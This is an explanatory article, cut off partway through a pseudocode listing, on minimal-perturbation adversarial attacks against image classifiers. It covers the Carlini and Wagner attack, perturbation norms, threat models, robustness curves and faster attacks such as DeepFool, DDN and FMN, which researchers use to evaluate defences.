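# Whether robustness to minimal-perturbation adversarial attacks transfers to other threat models

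## What are minimal-perturbation attacks and threat models?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "lorry" or "7". An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that the classifier returns the wrong label, often by a change too slight for a person to see. A minimal-perturbation attack, or minimum-norm attack, searches for the smallest change to a given input that causes an error. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced the best-known attack of this kind. Researchers use such attacks mainly to test defences, which are models trained or modified to resist tampering. A defence that withstands a search for small changes may still fail against larger changes or changes of a different kind.

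Research on adversarial attacks is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces it to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen edits to a spam email could get it past a simple text filter. Interest in the *smallest* changes came later, from an attempt to understand deep networks. Around 2014, Szegedy and colleagues wanted to see which features of an image a network relied on, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter its classification. They expected visible changes to the object or its background, but found changes that people could barely see.

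### From a picture to a label

A neural network receives a picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, with one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. A handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard dataset used in much of the early work, has 784 of them. The network uses these numbers to compute a score for each class, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the classifier returns the most probable class. If a picture of a 7 gets logits of 5 for "7", 3 for "1" and 1 for "9", the softmax gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest other logit, is 2.

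Every possible picture corresponds to a point in a space with one dimension for each number in the picture. The classifier divides that space into regions by label, and the decision boundary is the surface where regions meet and the top two logits tie. An attack moves a picture across the boundary. The length of the shortest such move is the picture's distance to the boundary.

A network's margin can grow greatly, making it far more confident, while the distance to its decision boundary hardly changes. Defensive distillation, an early defence, trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first one. Carlini and Wagner measured the total size of the logits at 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. Yet on MNIST, the average change their attack needed rose only from 1.76 to 2.2.

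### Two ways to pose the problem

Write $x$ for the original input, $y$ for its correct label, $\delta$ for the change and $C$ for the classifier. A minimal-perturbation attack tries to solve

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{such that} \quad C(x+\delta)\neq y \ \text{ and }\ x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

The second condition keeps the result a valid picture. A fixed-budget attack starts from a limit $\varepsilon$ instead and looks for any error inside it:

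$$\text{find } \delta \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon,\quad C(x+\delta)\neq y \ \text{ and }\ x+\delta \in [0,1]^n .$$

A fixed-budget attack usually maximizes a measure of the model's error within a set perturbation limit, so it doesn't stop at the decision boundary. A minimal-perturbation attack is designed to find the smallest change that causes a misclassification, so it stays close to the boundary. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) sorts published attacks this way and puts Carlini and Wagner's among those that seek success at minimal distortion. For each image, a minimal-perturbation attack gives the size of the change it needed, while a fixed-budget attack gives only whether it succeeded within the limit.

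Both problems require a way to measure the size of $\delta$, and the field has settled on four norms. For example, an image with only four pixels might be changed by $\delta = (0.3,\ 0,\ -0.4,\ 0)$.

| Norm | What it measures | Value for this change |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | how many values change | 2 |
| L1 | the sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.7 |
| L2 | their Euclidean length, $\sqrt{0.09+0.16}$ | 0.5 |
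| L∞ | the largest single change | 0.4 |

If the attacker spreads the change evenly, as $(0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25,\ 0.25)$, the L2 norm is still 0.5, but L0 doubles to 4, L1 rises to 1.0 and L∞ falls to 0.25. The norms constrain one another, but only loosely.

For CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets are 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞. The L∞ budget lets an attacker shift every colour value by up to eight of its 255 steps. None of the norms matches human perception exactly, and Carlini and Wagner declined to say which was best; they used L0, L2 and L∞ because earlier work had. At an L∞ budget of 0.5, no defence can do better than guessing, because an attacker can turn every picture into the same grey rectangle, as Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) observed in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

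### The robustness–perturbation curve

Distances have one great convenience. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that five test pictures have smallest L2 changes of 0, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.0. The 0 belongs to a picture that the model gets wrong without any attack. An attacker with budget $\varepsilon$ beats every picture whose distance is at most $\varepsilon$, so the robust accuracy, the share of pictures that the model still gets right, is the share of distances $d_i$ above the budget:

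$$\rho(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\,d_i > \varepsilon\,]$$

Here $N$ is the number of pictures and $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

| Budget ε | Distances above it | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4, 0.9, 1.3, 2.0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.9, 1.3, 2.0 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 1.3, 2.0 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 20% |
| 2.0 | none | 0% |

These values, plotted against the budget, form the robustness–perturbation curve. Running a minimal-perturbation attack once on each image gives the whole curve. A fixed-budget attack gives only one point, so the evaluator has to rerun it for each additional budget or do a binary search over budgets for each image.

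The whole curve matters because two models' curves can cross. If a second model has a distance of 0.7 on all five pictures, it scores 100% at a budget of 0.5, where the first model scores 60%, but 0% at a budget of 1.0, where the first model scores 40%. Rankings of real models also change with the budget. When Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, ranked 20 defended CIFAR-10 models over a range of L2 budgets, 17 of them moved by at least five places. Even within a single norm, a claim that one model is more robust than another needs to specify the budget.

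### Attacks give upper bounds

So far the distances have been exact. In practice nobody has a formula for the smallest change, so attacks search for it by following gradients (the directions in which the logits change fastest). Whatever they find is a genuine error, so the true distance is at most the one found. The measured curve therefore lies on or above the true one, and every published robust accuracy of this kind is either exact or an overestimate.

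A failed attack therefore proves very little. The defender needs to know that *no* attack works, which Carlini and colleagues call a "negative goal", and a list of failed attacks cannot establish it. Defensive distillation is the standard example. It cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner then attacked distilled networks in three norms and succeeded on every image in each. Two years later, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) demonstrated attacks on seven more defences in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. They also argued that if an attack takes ten seconds on one defence and one second on another, but finds equally small changes on both, the first defence is no more robust.

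For a very small network, it is possible to measure how loose the bounds are. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) trained an MNIST classifier with fewer than 100 hidden neurons and ran the Carlini and Wagner attack on ten images, targeting each of the nine wrong labels for every image. They then used a verification program, which can prove that no adversarial example exists within a given distance, to test smaller and smaller distances and narrow down the true minimum. In L∞, the program finished on 38 of the 90 cases, where the attack had found an average distance of 0.042 and the true average was 0.038. On a second copy of the network, hardened by adversarial training (training on attacked inputs generated along the way), it finished on 81 cases, with averages of 0.211 and 0.193. The average gap was about 12% for both networks.

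The attack came close on average, but in many cases the true minimum perturbation was 30% or 40% smaller than the one it found, because gradient descent had stopped at a local minimum. When the attack did badly on an image for one wrong label, it tended to do badly on that image for other labels too. Nobody can run this check on a network of realistic size, so we don't know whether 12% is typical elsewhere.

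### What goes into a threat model

A threat model is a set of assumptions about what an attacker wants, knows and is allowed to change. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses the same division into goals, knowledge and capabilities.

An attack may be untargeted, where any wrong label will do, or targeted, where the attacker wants a particular one. Sometimes only one kind of error helps the attacker. A malware author, for example, wants the detector to label malware as harmless, and gains nothing if it labels harmless software as malicious.

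An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model and all its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Evaluators normally assume white-box access, following the principle from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if its design leaks. The same principle calls for adaptive attacks, which are designed for the particular defence being tested. An off-the-shelf attack with default settings is a poor substitute because its makers tuned it on other models.

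The permitted change is usually defined by a norm and a budget, but it need not be. For example, a malware author may rewrite as much of the file as he likes, as long as it still functions. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) also counts computing effort among the attacker's capabilities. In their guide to evaluation, Carlini and colleagues gave a reason not to rely on limits to computing effort, arguing that few believable attackers could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

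A threat model also determines what counts as breaking a defence. If its makers claim robustness to L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example with an L∞ norm below 0.1 refutes the claim only if its L2 norm is also below 1.5. The guide still treats an example that exceeds the L2 limit as useful research, because it may show that the defence has little practical value. Success rates from different threat models are also not directly comparable. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, makes the same point about attacks as different as hidden backdoors and printed patches.

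The word "transfer" has two meanings here. Robustness transfer means that a defence's protection against one threat model also holds against another. Example transferability means that an image crafted to fool one model often fools another, even one with a different architecture and training data. Attackers who cannot see inside their target rely on this by building a substitute model, crafting adversarial images against it, and using those images on the target. A defence can resist such images yet fail to protect against other threat models, or the reverse.

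### The claim

Carlini and Wagner end their paper with two recommendations for people who build defences. The first is to show that high-confidence adversarial examples crafted on an undefended model don't transfer to the defended one. The second is to establish robustness in L2 because, they write, "a defense that prevents our L2 attack will prevent our other attacks".

Read literally, this claim covers three algorithms by the same two people, for L0, L2 and L∞. It is partly plausible because the L0 attack calls the L2 attack at every step and cannot start if the L2 attack finds nothing. The L∞ attack has no such dependence. The paper does not test the claim, because all three attacks always succeeded against its one defended model, the distilled network. A test would need a defence that stops the L2 attack, so that the other two could be tried against it. "Prevents" also means little without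 a limit on perturbation size, since an attacker with no limit can always replace the picture with one of another class.

The broader reading, that resistance to the smallest L2 change protects against other threat models generally, is the one that matters in practice. Carlini later came close to denying it in the 2019 guide he co-wrote. He and his co-authors argued that robustness in norms such as L2 does not imply robustness under more realistic threat models, but that a lack of robustness in those norms almost certainly implies a lack under realistic ones. On that view, the L2 attack is useful for rejecting a defence, but surviving it is weak evidence that the defence works. The broad claim could fail in four ways.

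- A stronger search may succeed where the original one failed. The defence then obstructed the attack without moving the boundary, and the small changes were there all along. Strictly speaking this is an error about the original threat model, with no robustness to transfer in the first place.

- The attacker may make a larger or more confident change. A minimal adversarial example sits right beside the boundary, and *confident* here means that the wrong class wins by a wide gap in logits. When an attack asks for no such gap, according to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), any slight further disturbance may restore the right answer. A defence could exploit that fragility and stop nothing sturdier. Biggio and Roli call it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimal at all: a real attacker, they argue, will use whatever room there is to make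 the error as secure as possible.

- The attacker may work in another norm. The two four-pixel changes above have the same L2 length and little else in common, and Scionis and colleagues found that a high rank in one norm did not imply a high rank in the others.

- The change may fall outside all the norms. Turning a photograph by a few degrees alters a great many pixel values, often by a lot, and a person still sees the same object. Gilmer, Adams and Goodfellow (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, went further and described most work on defences as the study of abstract "toy games" unconnected to any specific security concern.

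## How does the Carlini and Wagner attack find a smallest change?

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the first method for finding such changes in deep networks. The method looks for the image closest to $x$ to which the network gives a chosen wrong label $t$. A search that follows gradients can't solve this problem as stated. Changing a pixel slightly almost always leaves the label the same, so the label's gradient is zero, and at the boundary the label jumps. The label therefore doesn't indicate which direction the boundary is in or how far away it is.

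Random guessing is no substitute for searching for the change. Szegedy and colleagues found changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (as a root mean square) that made one small MNIST network misclassify every training image. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, nearly twice as large, caused no errors.

They therefore replaced the condition on the label with a quantity that does vary smoothly. Cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers minimize in training, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to a label. The new problem was

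$$\min_{\delta}\ c\,\lVert\delta\rVert + \text{loss}_t(x+\delta)\quad\text{such that}\quad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n ,$$

where $\text{loss}_t$ is the cross-entropy for the target label and $c$ is a positive weight. They solved it with L-BFGS, a standard optimizer, in a version that keeps every variable within set bounds, and the method became known as the L-BFGS attack. They repeated the search for different values of $c$. (Their paper asks for the minimum $c$ that works, but since $c$ multiplies the distance, the largest workable value is the one that gives the closest image.) The method would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, meaning shaped like a single bowl. Deep networks don't have convex losses, so the result is an approximation.

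Carlini and Wagner kept this plan but moved $c$ from the distance to the loss, kept pixels valid in a different way, changed the optimizer and, most importantly, changed the loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) treats the new loss as the only real difference between the two formulations.

### The logit loss

For a target label $t$, the L2 attack uses

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\ -\kappa\Big),$$

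where $Z(x')_i$ is the logit for class $i$. The inner difference is the amount by which the target trails the strongest other class. The picture of a 7 in the previous section had logits of 5 for "7", 3 for "1" and 1 for "9", so the loss is 2 if the target is "1" and 4 if it is "9". When the target takes the lead, the difference turns negative. The confidence parameter κ is the lead at which the loss stops falling. At κ = 0 the attack gains nothing by going beyond a tie.

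The full objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\ \lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta).$$

The first term pulls the image towards the original and the second pulls it towards the target label, with $c$ setting their relative strength. With κ = 0, the second term is zero once the image has the target label, so only the distance is left to minimize. The image then moves back towards the original until it recrosses the boundary and the second term becomes positive again. As *Smooth Adversarial Examples* describes it, the search ends up oscillating around the boundary, and the attack keeps the successful image with the smallest change. The attack fails if no image succeeded.

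### An example with two pixels

Take a linear model with two classes, an input of two pixels and a margin of 1. Raising the first pixel lowers the margin by 3 per unit, and raising the second lowers it by 4. The remaining margin after a change is $1-3\delta_1-4\delta_2$, and the attack minimizes

$$\delta_1^2+\delta_2^2 + c\cdot\max(1-3\delta_1-4\delta_2,\ 0).$$

As long as some margin remains, setting the derivatives to zero gives $2\delta_1=3c$ and $2\delta_2=4c$, so the best change is $(1.5c,\ 2c)$. This leaves a margin of $1-12.5c$, which reaches zero at $c=0.08$.

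| c | Change | L2 length | Remaining margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | (0.03, 0.04) | 0.05 | 0.75 |
| 0.04 | (0.06, 0.08) | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.08 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.16 | (0.12, 0.16) | 0.20 | 0 |

Geometry confirms the answer. The distance from a point to a straight boundary is the margin divided by the length of the weight vector, here 1/5. (A tie isn't quite an error, so an implementation has to ask for slightly more. A required logit gap of 0.01 would raise the length from 0.200 to 0.202.)

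If $c$ is too small, the attack keeps the change small and never reaches the boundary. If $c$ is too large, the result in this example is unaffected, because moving past the boundary doesn't reduce the loss any further. In a deep network, however, a large $c$ makes the first steps go in whatever direction cuts the loss fastest, almost regardless of distance, and the search can settle on an adversarial example farther away than necessary. When Carlini and Wagner tried values from 0.01 to 100 on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but with larger changes.

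Carlini and Wagner use the smallest $c$ that succeeds. In 70% of cases, this gave a change within 5% of the best that any $c$ could produce, and in 98% of cases, the change was within 30% of the best. They find this $c$ by binary search. In the two-pixel example, 0.04 fails and 0.16 succeeds, so they next try the midpoint, 0.10. That succeeds, 0.07 fails, 0.085 succeeds, and the interval narrows toward 0.08.

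### What a positive κ adds

For a positive κ, the wrong class's logit must exceed the right one's by κ, so the change must satisfy $3\delta_1+4\delta_2 = 1+\kappa$. The shortest such change has length $(1+\kappa)/5$, and the smallest sufficient $c$ is $0.08(1+\kappa)$. At κ = 1 the change doubles to (0.24, 0.32), with a length of 0.4. At κ = 4 the length is 1.0. After the softmax, a class that leads by κ is $e^{\kappa}$ times as probable as the runner-up, so κ = 4 makes the wrong class about 55 times as probable as the right one. With only two classes, the model gives the wrong class a probability of 98%.

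Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 when measuring distances. The code in *l2 attack*, an adapted copy of their program, also defaults to κ = 0 and starts its search for $c$ at 0.001.

The same κ can require changes of different sizes on different networks, because logits have no fixed scale. Suppose we multiply the margin and both weights in the example by ten. Every input keeps its label, and the distance to the boundary is still 0.2. But a lead of κ = 1 now takes a change of length 0.22 instead of 0.4.

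### Keeping pixels valid

The attack must also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. The optimizer in the L-BFGS attack enforces such bounds, but most optimizers don't, so Carlini and Wagner tried three ways to enforce them. The first was to clip the image back into range after every step. This interferes with optimizers that carry over information from earlier steps, because the image they continue from isn't the one they computed. The second was to clip only inside the loss. A pixel that has drifted to 1.3 then counts as 1 and its gradient is zero, so the optimizer has no signal to bring it back into range.

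They settled on a change of variables:

$$x_i+\delta_i = \tfrac12\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big).$$

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, so every value of $w_i$ corresponds to a valid pixel and the optimizer can search over $w$ without limits. For example, $w_i=0$ gives 0.5, $w_i=1$ gives 0.88 and $w_i=3$ gives 0.998. Pure black and pure white would need an infinite $w_i$, which a slight rescaling avoids.

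The tanh trick allowed a free choice of optimizer, but it didn't make the changes smaller than clipping after each step did. With the logit loss and random target labels on MNIST, the average change was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step, and 4.11 with clipping inside the loss.

### Running the search

Carlini and Wagner used Adam, a form of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each variable according to its recent gradients. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions, but more slowly. In their tests of different loss functions, they ran 20 rounds of binary search over $c$ with 10,000 Adam steps in each, though in 92% of cases Adam had come to within 95% of the optimum after 1,000 steps.

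Gradient descent can still get stuck in a local minimum, a point from which every small step gives a worse result even though a better point exists elsewhere. To address this, Carlini and Wagner start the search from several random points near the original image, each no farther from it than the closest adversarial example found so far.

Later evidence suggests that this helps only a little. When Carlini and colleagues compared the attack with proven minima on a tiny network, they found that taking random steps before gradient descent made no significant difference. A small first step towards the true minimum led the search to it, but an attacker doesn't know that direction in advance. In the worst cases, gradient descent first moved away from the true minimum for most target labels. For one image of a 9 on the adversarially trained network, the true minimum changes in L∞ were 21% to 47%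 smaller than those the attack had found.

The search treats pixel values as continuous, but a stored image has whole-number values from 0 to 255, so the attack rounds its result to the nearest whole values. Earlier researchers could mostly ignore rounding because it seldom undoes a change of 10% to every pixel, but it can matter when the changes are only one or two steps out of 255. When rounding made an attack fail, Carlini and Wagner repaired the image by adjusting one pixel value at a time, and this repair never failed. They measured all their success rates after rounding.

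### Seven losses compared

The logit loss was the winner of a trial. Carlini and Wagner tested seven losses on 1,000 MNIST cases each, combining every loss with all three ways of keeping pixels valid. With tanh and a random target label, the results were:

| Loss | Mean L2 change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.35 | 100% |
| Gap between the highest other probability and the target's | 3.22 | 44% |
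| Smoothed version of the probability gap | 3.47 | 44% |
| Target's shortfall from a probability of 0.5 | 4.03 | 55% |
| Another logarithm of the target's probability | 3.58 | 100% |
| Logit gap | 3.47 | 100% |
| Smoothed version of the logit gap | 3.53 | 100% |

The means cover only successful attacks, so the 3.22 in the second row doesn't show that the loss works well. The attack failed on more than half the cases, probably the harder ones. The table's distances are useful only for ranking the losses, since the L2 attack averaged 1.76 for random targets in the paper's main MNIST comparison.

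Of the seven losses Carlini and Wagner compared, the three built on raw probabilities failed about half the time. The other four always succeeded, and cross-entropy was the worst of these, with changes about 25% larger than those found with the logit gap. Carlini and Wagner nevertheless call cross-entropy the worst of all seven.

Carlini and Wagner explain this by looking at the straight line between an image and its adversarial version. The target's logit rises almost linearly along this line, so its probability follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat near the original image and steep near the boundary. They measured an average gradient of about $2^{-20}$, or one millionth, at the original and $2^{-1}$ at the closest adversarial example. $c$ must therefore be huge for the search to make progress at first, but near the boundary the same $c$ is far too large, and the loss term outweighs the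 distance term. For the loss based on a shortfall from 0.5, the average $c$ was indeed about a million.

This argument is convincing for losses built on raw probabilities, but Carlini and Wagner extend it to cross-entropy, where it fits less well. When the target's probability is close to zero, the logarithm cancels the flat start, so cross-entropy falls about as fast as the logit gap does. Cross-entropy's clearer weakness is that it never reaches zero, so even after the attack succeeds, it keeps rewarding extra confidence, which makes the change larger. In the two-pixel example with $c=1$, the logit loss still gives a change of length 0.2, but cross-entropy gives about 0.48. Cross-entropy gives 0.2 only if $c$ is exactly 0.16. Neither the flat start nor the reward for extra confidence explains why another loss that uses the logarithm of the target's probability came within about 3% of the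 logit gap.

### The L0 attack

The L0 norm is a count, and a count is useless to gradient descent, because a pixel altered by 0.001 counts as much as one altered by 0.9. For colour images Carlini and Wagner count pixels, so altering one, two or all three colour values of a pixel adds 1. Their L0 attack uses the L2 attack to work out which pixels it can do without:

1. Run the L2 attack on all the pixels that are still free to change.
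2. For each free pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of the loss at that pixel. The product estimates how much of the fall in the loss is due to that pixel.
3. Freeze the pixel with the smallest contribution at its original value.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and return the last image that succeeded.

In the two-pixel example, the L2 attack finds (0.12, 0.16). The first pixel contributes 3 × 0.12 = 0.36 to closing the margin and the second contributes 4 × 0.16 = 0.64, so the L0 attack freezes the first. The L2 attack can then change only the second pixel, and it finds (0, 0.25). With that pixel frozen too, the L2 attack fails, so the answer is one changed pixel. Freezing the pixel that changed least would be simpler, but in Carlini and Wagner's tests it left 1.5 times as many changed pixels.

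The attack starts $c$ at a very low value, such as 0.0001, and doubles it until the L2 attack succeeds or $c$ passes a fixed limit. Each round begins from the previous round's solution because freezing one more pixel usually changes the solution very little.

Carlini's program *l0_attack.py* (2016) takes further shortcuts. It ends each L2 run at the first success, and it can freeze several pixels per round, up to nine on an MNIST digit. Since the attack never unfreezes a pixel, a bad early choice may leave the final set of pixels larger than the smallest possible set.

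### The L∞ attack

The L∞ norm has a gradient, but following it works poorly because the norm depends only on the largest single change. A search that penalizes the norm reduces that change and ignores all the others. Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and another by slightly less. The search reduces the first while the second is free to grow. On the next step the second is the largest, so the search reduces it while the first is free to grow, and the search keeps alternating between the two without making progress.

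Carlini and Wagner instead penalize every change above a threshold τ:

$$\min_{\delta}\ c\cdot f(x+\delta)+\sum_i \max(\delta_i-\tau,\ 0).$$

The threshold τ starts at 1. If every change in the solution is below τ, the attack multiplies τ by 0.9 and searches again from where it left off. Otherwise, it stops. The attack chooses $c$ by doubling, as in the L0 attack.

In the two-pixel example, the smallest L∞ change moves both pixels by 1/7, or 0.143, because 3/7 + 4/7 = 1. After 18 reductions the threshold is 0.150, which the attack can still meet. After 19 it is 0.135, which is too small for any change to succeed. Reducing the threshold by 10% at a time limits how precisely it locates the minimum.

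| Attack | Change found | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (0.12, 0.16) | 2 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| L0 | (0, 0.25) | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| L∞ (exact minimum) | (0.143, 0.143) | 2 | 0.202 | 0.143 |

### Results on undefended models

In 2016, Carlini and Wagner compared their three attacks with the best earlier ones on three networks with no defence. They trained two small networks themselves, one with 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and one with 80% on CIFAR-10, where the best models of the time reached 95%. The third was Inception v3, a pre-trained network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. They used 1,000 images from each dataset.

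Their attacks always aim at a particular wrong label, so the result depends on which one. They report the easiest label for each image (the best case), a random one (the average case) and the hardest (the worst case). On ImageNet they approximated the best and worst cases by trying 100 labels per image. The earlier attacks were:

- JSMA, an L0 attack that starts with no changed pixels and adds them two at a time;
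- DeepFool, an L2 attack that treats the network as linear at each step;
- the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in a single step, up or down according to the sign of its gradient;
- the iterative gradient sign method, which does the same in many small steps.

The mean changes in the best case were:

| Norm | Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
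| L0 | Carlini and Wagner | 8.5 | 5.9 | 48 |
| L0 | JSMA (better of two versions) | 17 | 20 | could not run |
| L2 | Carlini and Wagner | 1.36 | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| L2 | DeepFool | 2.11 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| L∞ | Carlini and Wagner | 0.13 | 0.0092 | 0.004 |
| L∞ | Fast gradient sign | 0.22 | 0.015 | 0.004 |
| L∞ | Iterative gradient sign | 0.14 | 0.0078 | 0.004 |

The L2 attack has its clearest lead on CIFAR-10, where its average change is a fifth of DeepFool's. That average includes pictures the network already got wrong, which count as 0. On MNIST the L2 attack's average is about two-thirds of DeepFool's, so the paper's summary that its L0 and L2 attacks need changes 2 to 10 times smaller than earlier ones overstates the gain there. In L∞ the iterative gradient sign method did about as well as the new attack and was slightly better on CIFAR-10, despite the claim in the paper's abstract that the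 new attacks are "never worse".

The L∞ attacks differ more when the target label is harder to reach. The fast gradient sign method reached a random target on 42% of MNIST images, 51% of CIFAR-10 images and 2% of ImageNet images, while the Carlini and Wagner attack always succeeded. For random ImageNet targets, the iterative method succeeded on 99% of images, but its average change was 0.01, compared with 0.006 for the Carlini and Wagner attack. The size of the change also depends heavily on the target. On ImageNet, the L2 attack needed a change of 0.32 for the easiest label, 0.96 for a random one and 2.22 for the hardest.

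JSMA could not run on ImageNet because it examines pairs of values, and an ImageNet image has about $2^{36}$ pairs. The new L0 attack changed 410 pixels on average to get an ImageNet image classified as a randomly chosen target class. This was about 0.5% of the image, compared with about 2% on MNIST, where the attack needed to change 16 pixels.

The L2 changes were almost never visible. An exception was a 7 that the network classified as a 6 after the attack. The L0 changes to MNIST digits were usually visible. Carlini and Wagner also started from a black image and looked for the smallest change that would make the network classify it as each digit. Several of the images that other researchers had made this way with JSMA looked like the target digit, but none of the images made with the new attacks did.

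Two years later, *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2* (2018) proposed a faster attack called DDN, but still described the Carlini and Wagner attack as the most effective white-box attack in L2. Newer attacks have since outperformed it when computation is limited. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks with at most 2,000 queries per image, counting each forward or backward pass through the model as one query. DDN came first in L2, and the Carlini and Wagner attack was not in the top five for any norm, though the researchers had to shorten its usual search considerably to fit the limit. It is still a common reference point, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes it as a stronger test of defences than the fast gradient sign method.

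## What do minimal-perturbation attacks cost to run?

Most of a minimal-perturbation attack's running time goes to running the model, so researchers usually measure its computation in queries to the model. Times in seconds also depend on the hardware and the code, so Carlini and Wagner chose not to publish exact times. Their L2 code ran hundreds of attacks at once on a graphics processor, which made it 10 to 100 times faster, but they hadn't parallelized their L0 and L∞ attacks in this way.

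Each step of gradient descent takes two queries, one for the forward pass and one for the backward pass. In their loss comparison, Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 Adam steps for each of 20 values of $c$, which comes to 400,000 queries for one image and one target label. Runs usually came close to the optimum within 1,000 steps, and stopping there would have reduced the total to 40,000 queries. The attack targets one label at a time, so finding the easiest of the nine wrong labels on MNIST takes nine times as many queries.

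Carlini and Wagner estimated that their attacks were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones in L2 and L∞, and 10 times slower than the iterative gradient sign method. Their L0 attack was 2 to 10 times slower than JSMA, after they had sped up JSMA's code. No attack took more than a few minutes on any image, so running time is hardly an obstacle for an attacker. It is a bigger problem for an evaluator with thousands of images and dozens of defences, or for anyone who wants to run the attack at every step of training.

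Each step of a minimal-perturbation attack takes little time. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, timed five L2 attacks on a CIFAR-10 network. The Carlini and Wagner attack took 25.9 milliseconds per query, and the fastest attack took 24.1. The Carlini and Wagner attack is slow overall because it restarts the optimization for every value of $c$ it tries. Most of the faster attacks save work by not using $c$.

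### DeepFool

DeepFool is older than the Carlini and Wagner attack and never had a $c$. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with the case of a linear model, where the smallest change has an exact formula. If $m(x)$ is the margin and $w$ is its gradient, the shortest change that closes the margin is

$$r = -\frac{m(x)}{\lVert w\rVert_2^2}\,w .$$

In the two-pixel example from the previous section, the margin is 1 and its gradient is (−3, −4), so the formula gives the perturbation (0.12, 0.16). The Carlini and Wagner attack needs a binary search to find it.

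With more than two classes, each wrong class has its own boundary. DeepFool estimates the distance to each boundary by dividing the logit gap by the length of that gap's gradient, then moves towards the nearest one. The picture of a 7 had a logit gap of 2 to "1" and 4 to "9". If the two gradients had lengths of 4 and 10 (invented numbers), the estimated distances would be 0.5 and 0.4, and DeepFool would move towards "9" even though "1" has the higher logit. DeepFool needs a gradient for every class, so each step takes more computation as the number of classes grows.

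A deep network isn't linear, so DeepFool recomputes the gradients at the new point and takes another step, repeating this until the label changes. It then enlarges the whole change by 2% to make sure the image crosses the boundary, but doesn't search for a smaller one. Suppose that changing a single pixel by $\delta$ leaves a margin of $1-2\delta-\delta^2$, which reaches zero at $\delta=0.414$. DeepFool's first step is 0.5, which changes the label, so it stops and returns 0.51, 23% more than necessary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledged that the method might not reach the optimum.

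It was fast, though. On a CIFAR-10 network, running on a 2015 laptop, DeepFool took 1.1 seconds per image and the L-BFGS attack took more than 50. Their changes were almost the same size, at 2.3% and 2.4% of the image's own L2 length. The fast gradient sign method took 0.18 seconds, but its changes came to 12%. (That last figure is a little unfair, since the fast gradient sign method is an L∞ attack.)

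DeepFool's formula also adapts to other norms. For L∞, it divides the margin by the sum of the gradient's absolute values and moves every pixel by the result. In the two-pixel example, each pixel moves by 1/7, which is the exact minimum. The Carlini and Wagner L∞ attack could only place that minimum between two thresholds.

### DDN and FMN

DDN, the 2018 attack from the previous section, handles the direction and length of the change separately. At each step it moves the change in the direction that most favours an error, then rescales it to a set length ε. DDN lowers ε for the next step if the resulting image fools the model and raises it otherwise. A single run can therefore converge on the boundary without restarting for each value of $c$.

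Rescaling works well in L2 but badly in other norms, especially L0 and L1, where it makes it harder for the attack to explore nearby changes and find a good direction. Pintor and colleagues designed the fast minimum-norm attack, or FMN, to keep DDN's adjustable length and work in all four norms. FMN treats ε as a radius that the change may not exceed, so it can also try changes that are smaller than ε. In simplified form, the untargeted version is:

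```
change = 0, radius = 0, best = none
repeat K times:
    m = margin of the changed image
    g = gradient of m
    if m >= 0:                        # label still correct
        if best is none:
            radius = size(change) + m / dual_size(g)
        else:
            radius = radius * (1 + gamma)
    else:                             # label wrong
        if best is none or size(change) <= size(best):
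            best = change
        radius = min(radius * (1 - gamma), size(best))
    change = change - alpha * g / length(g)
    pull change back inside the radius
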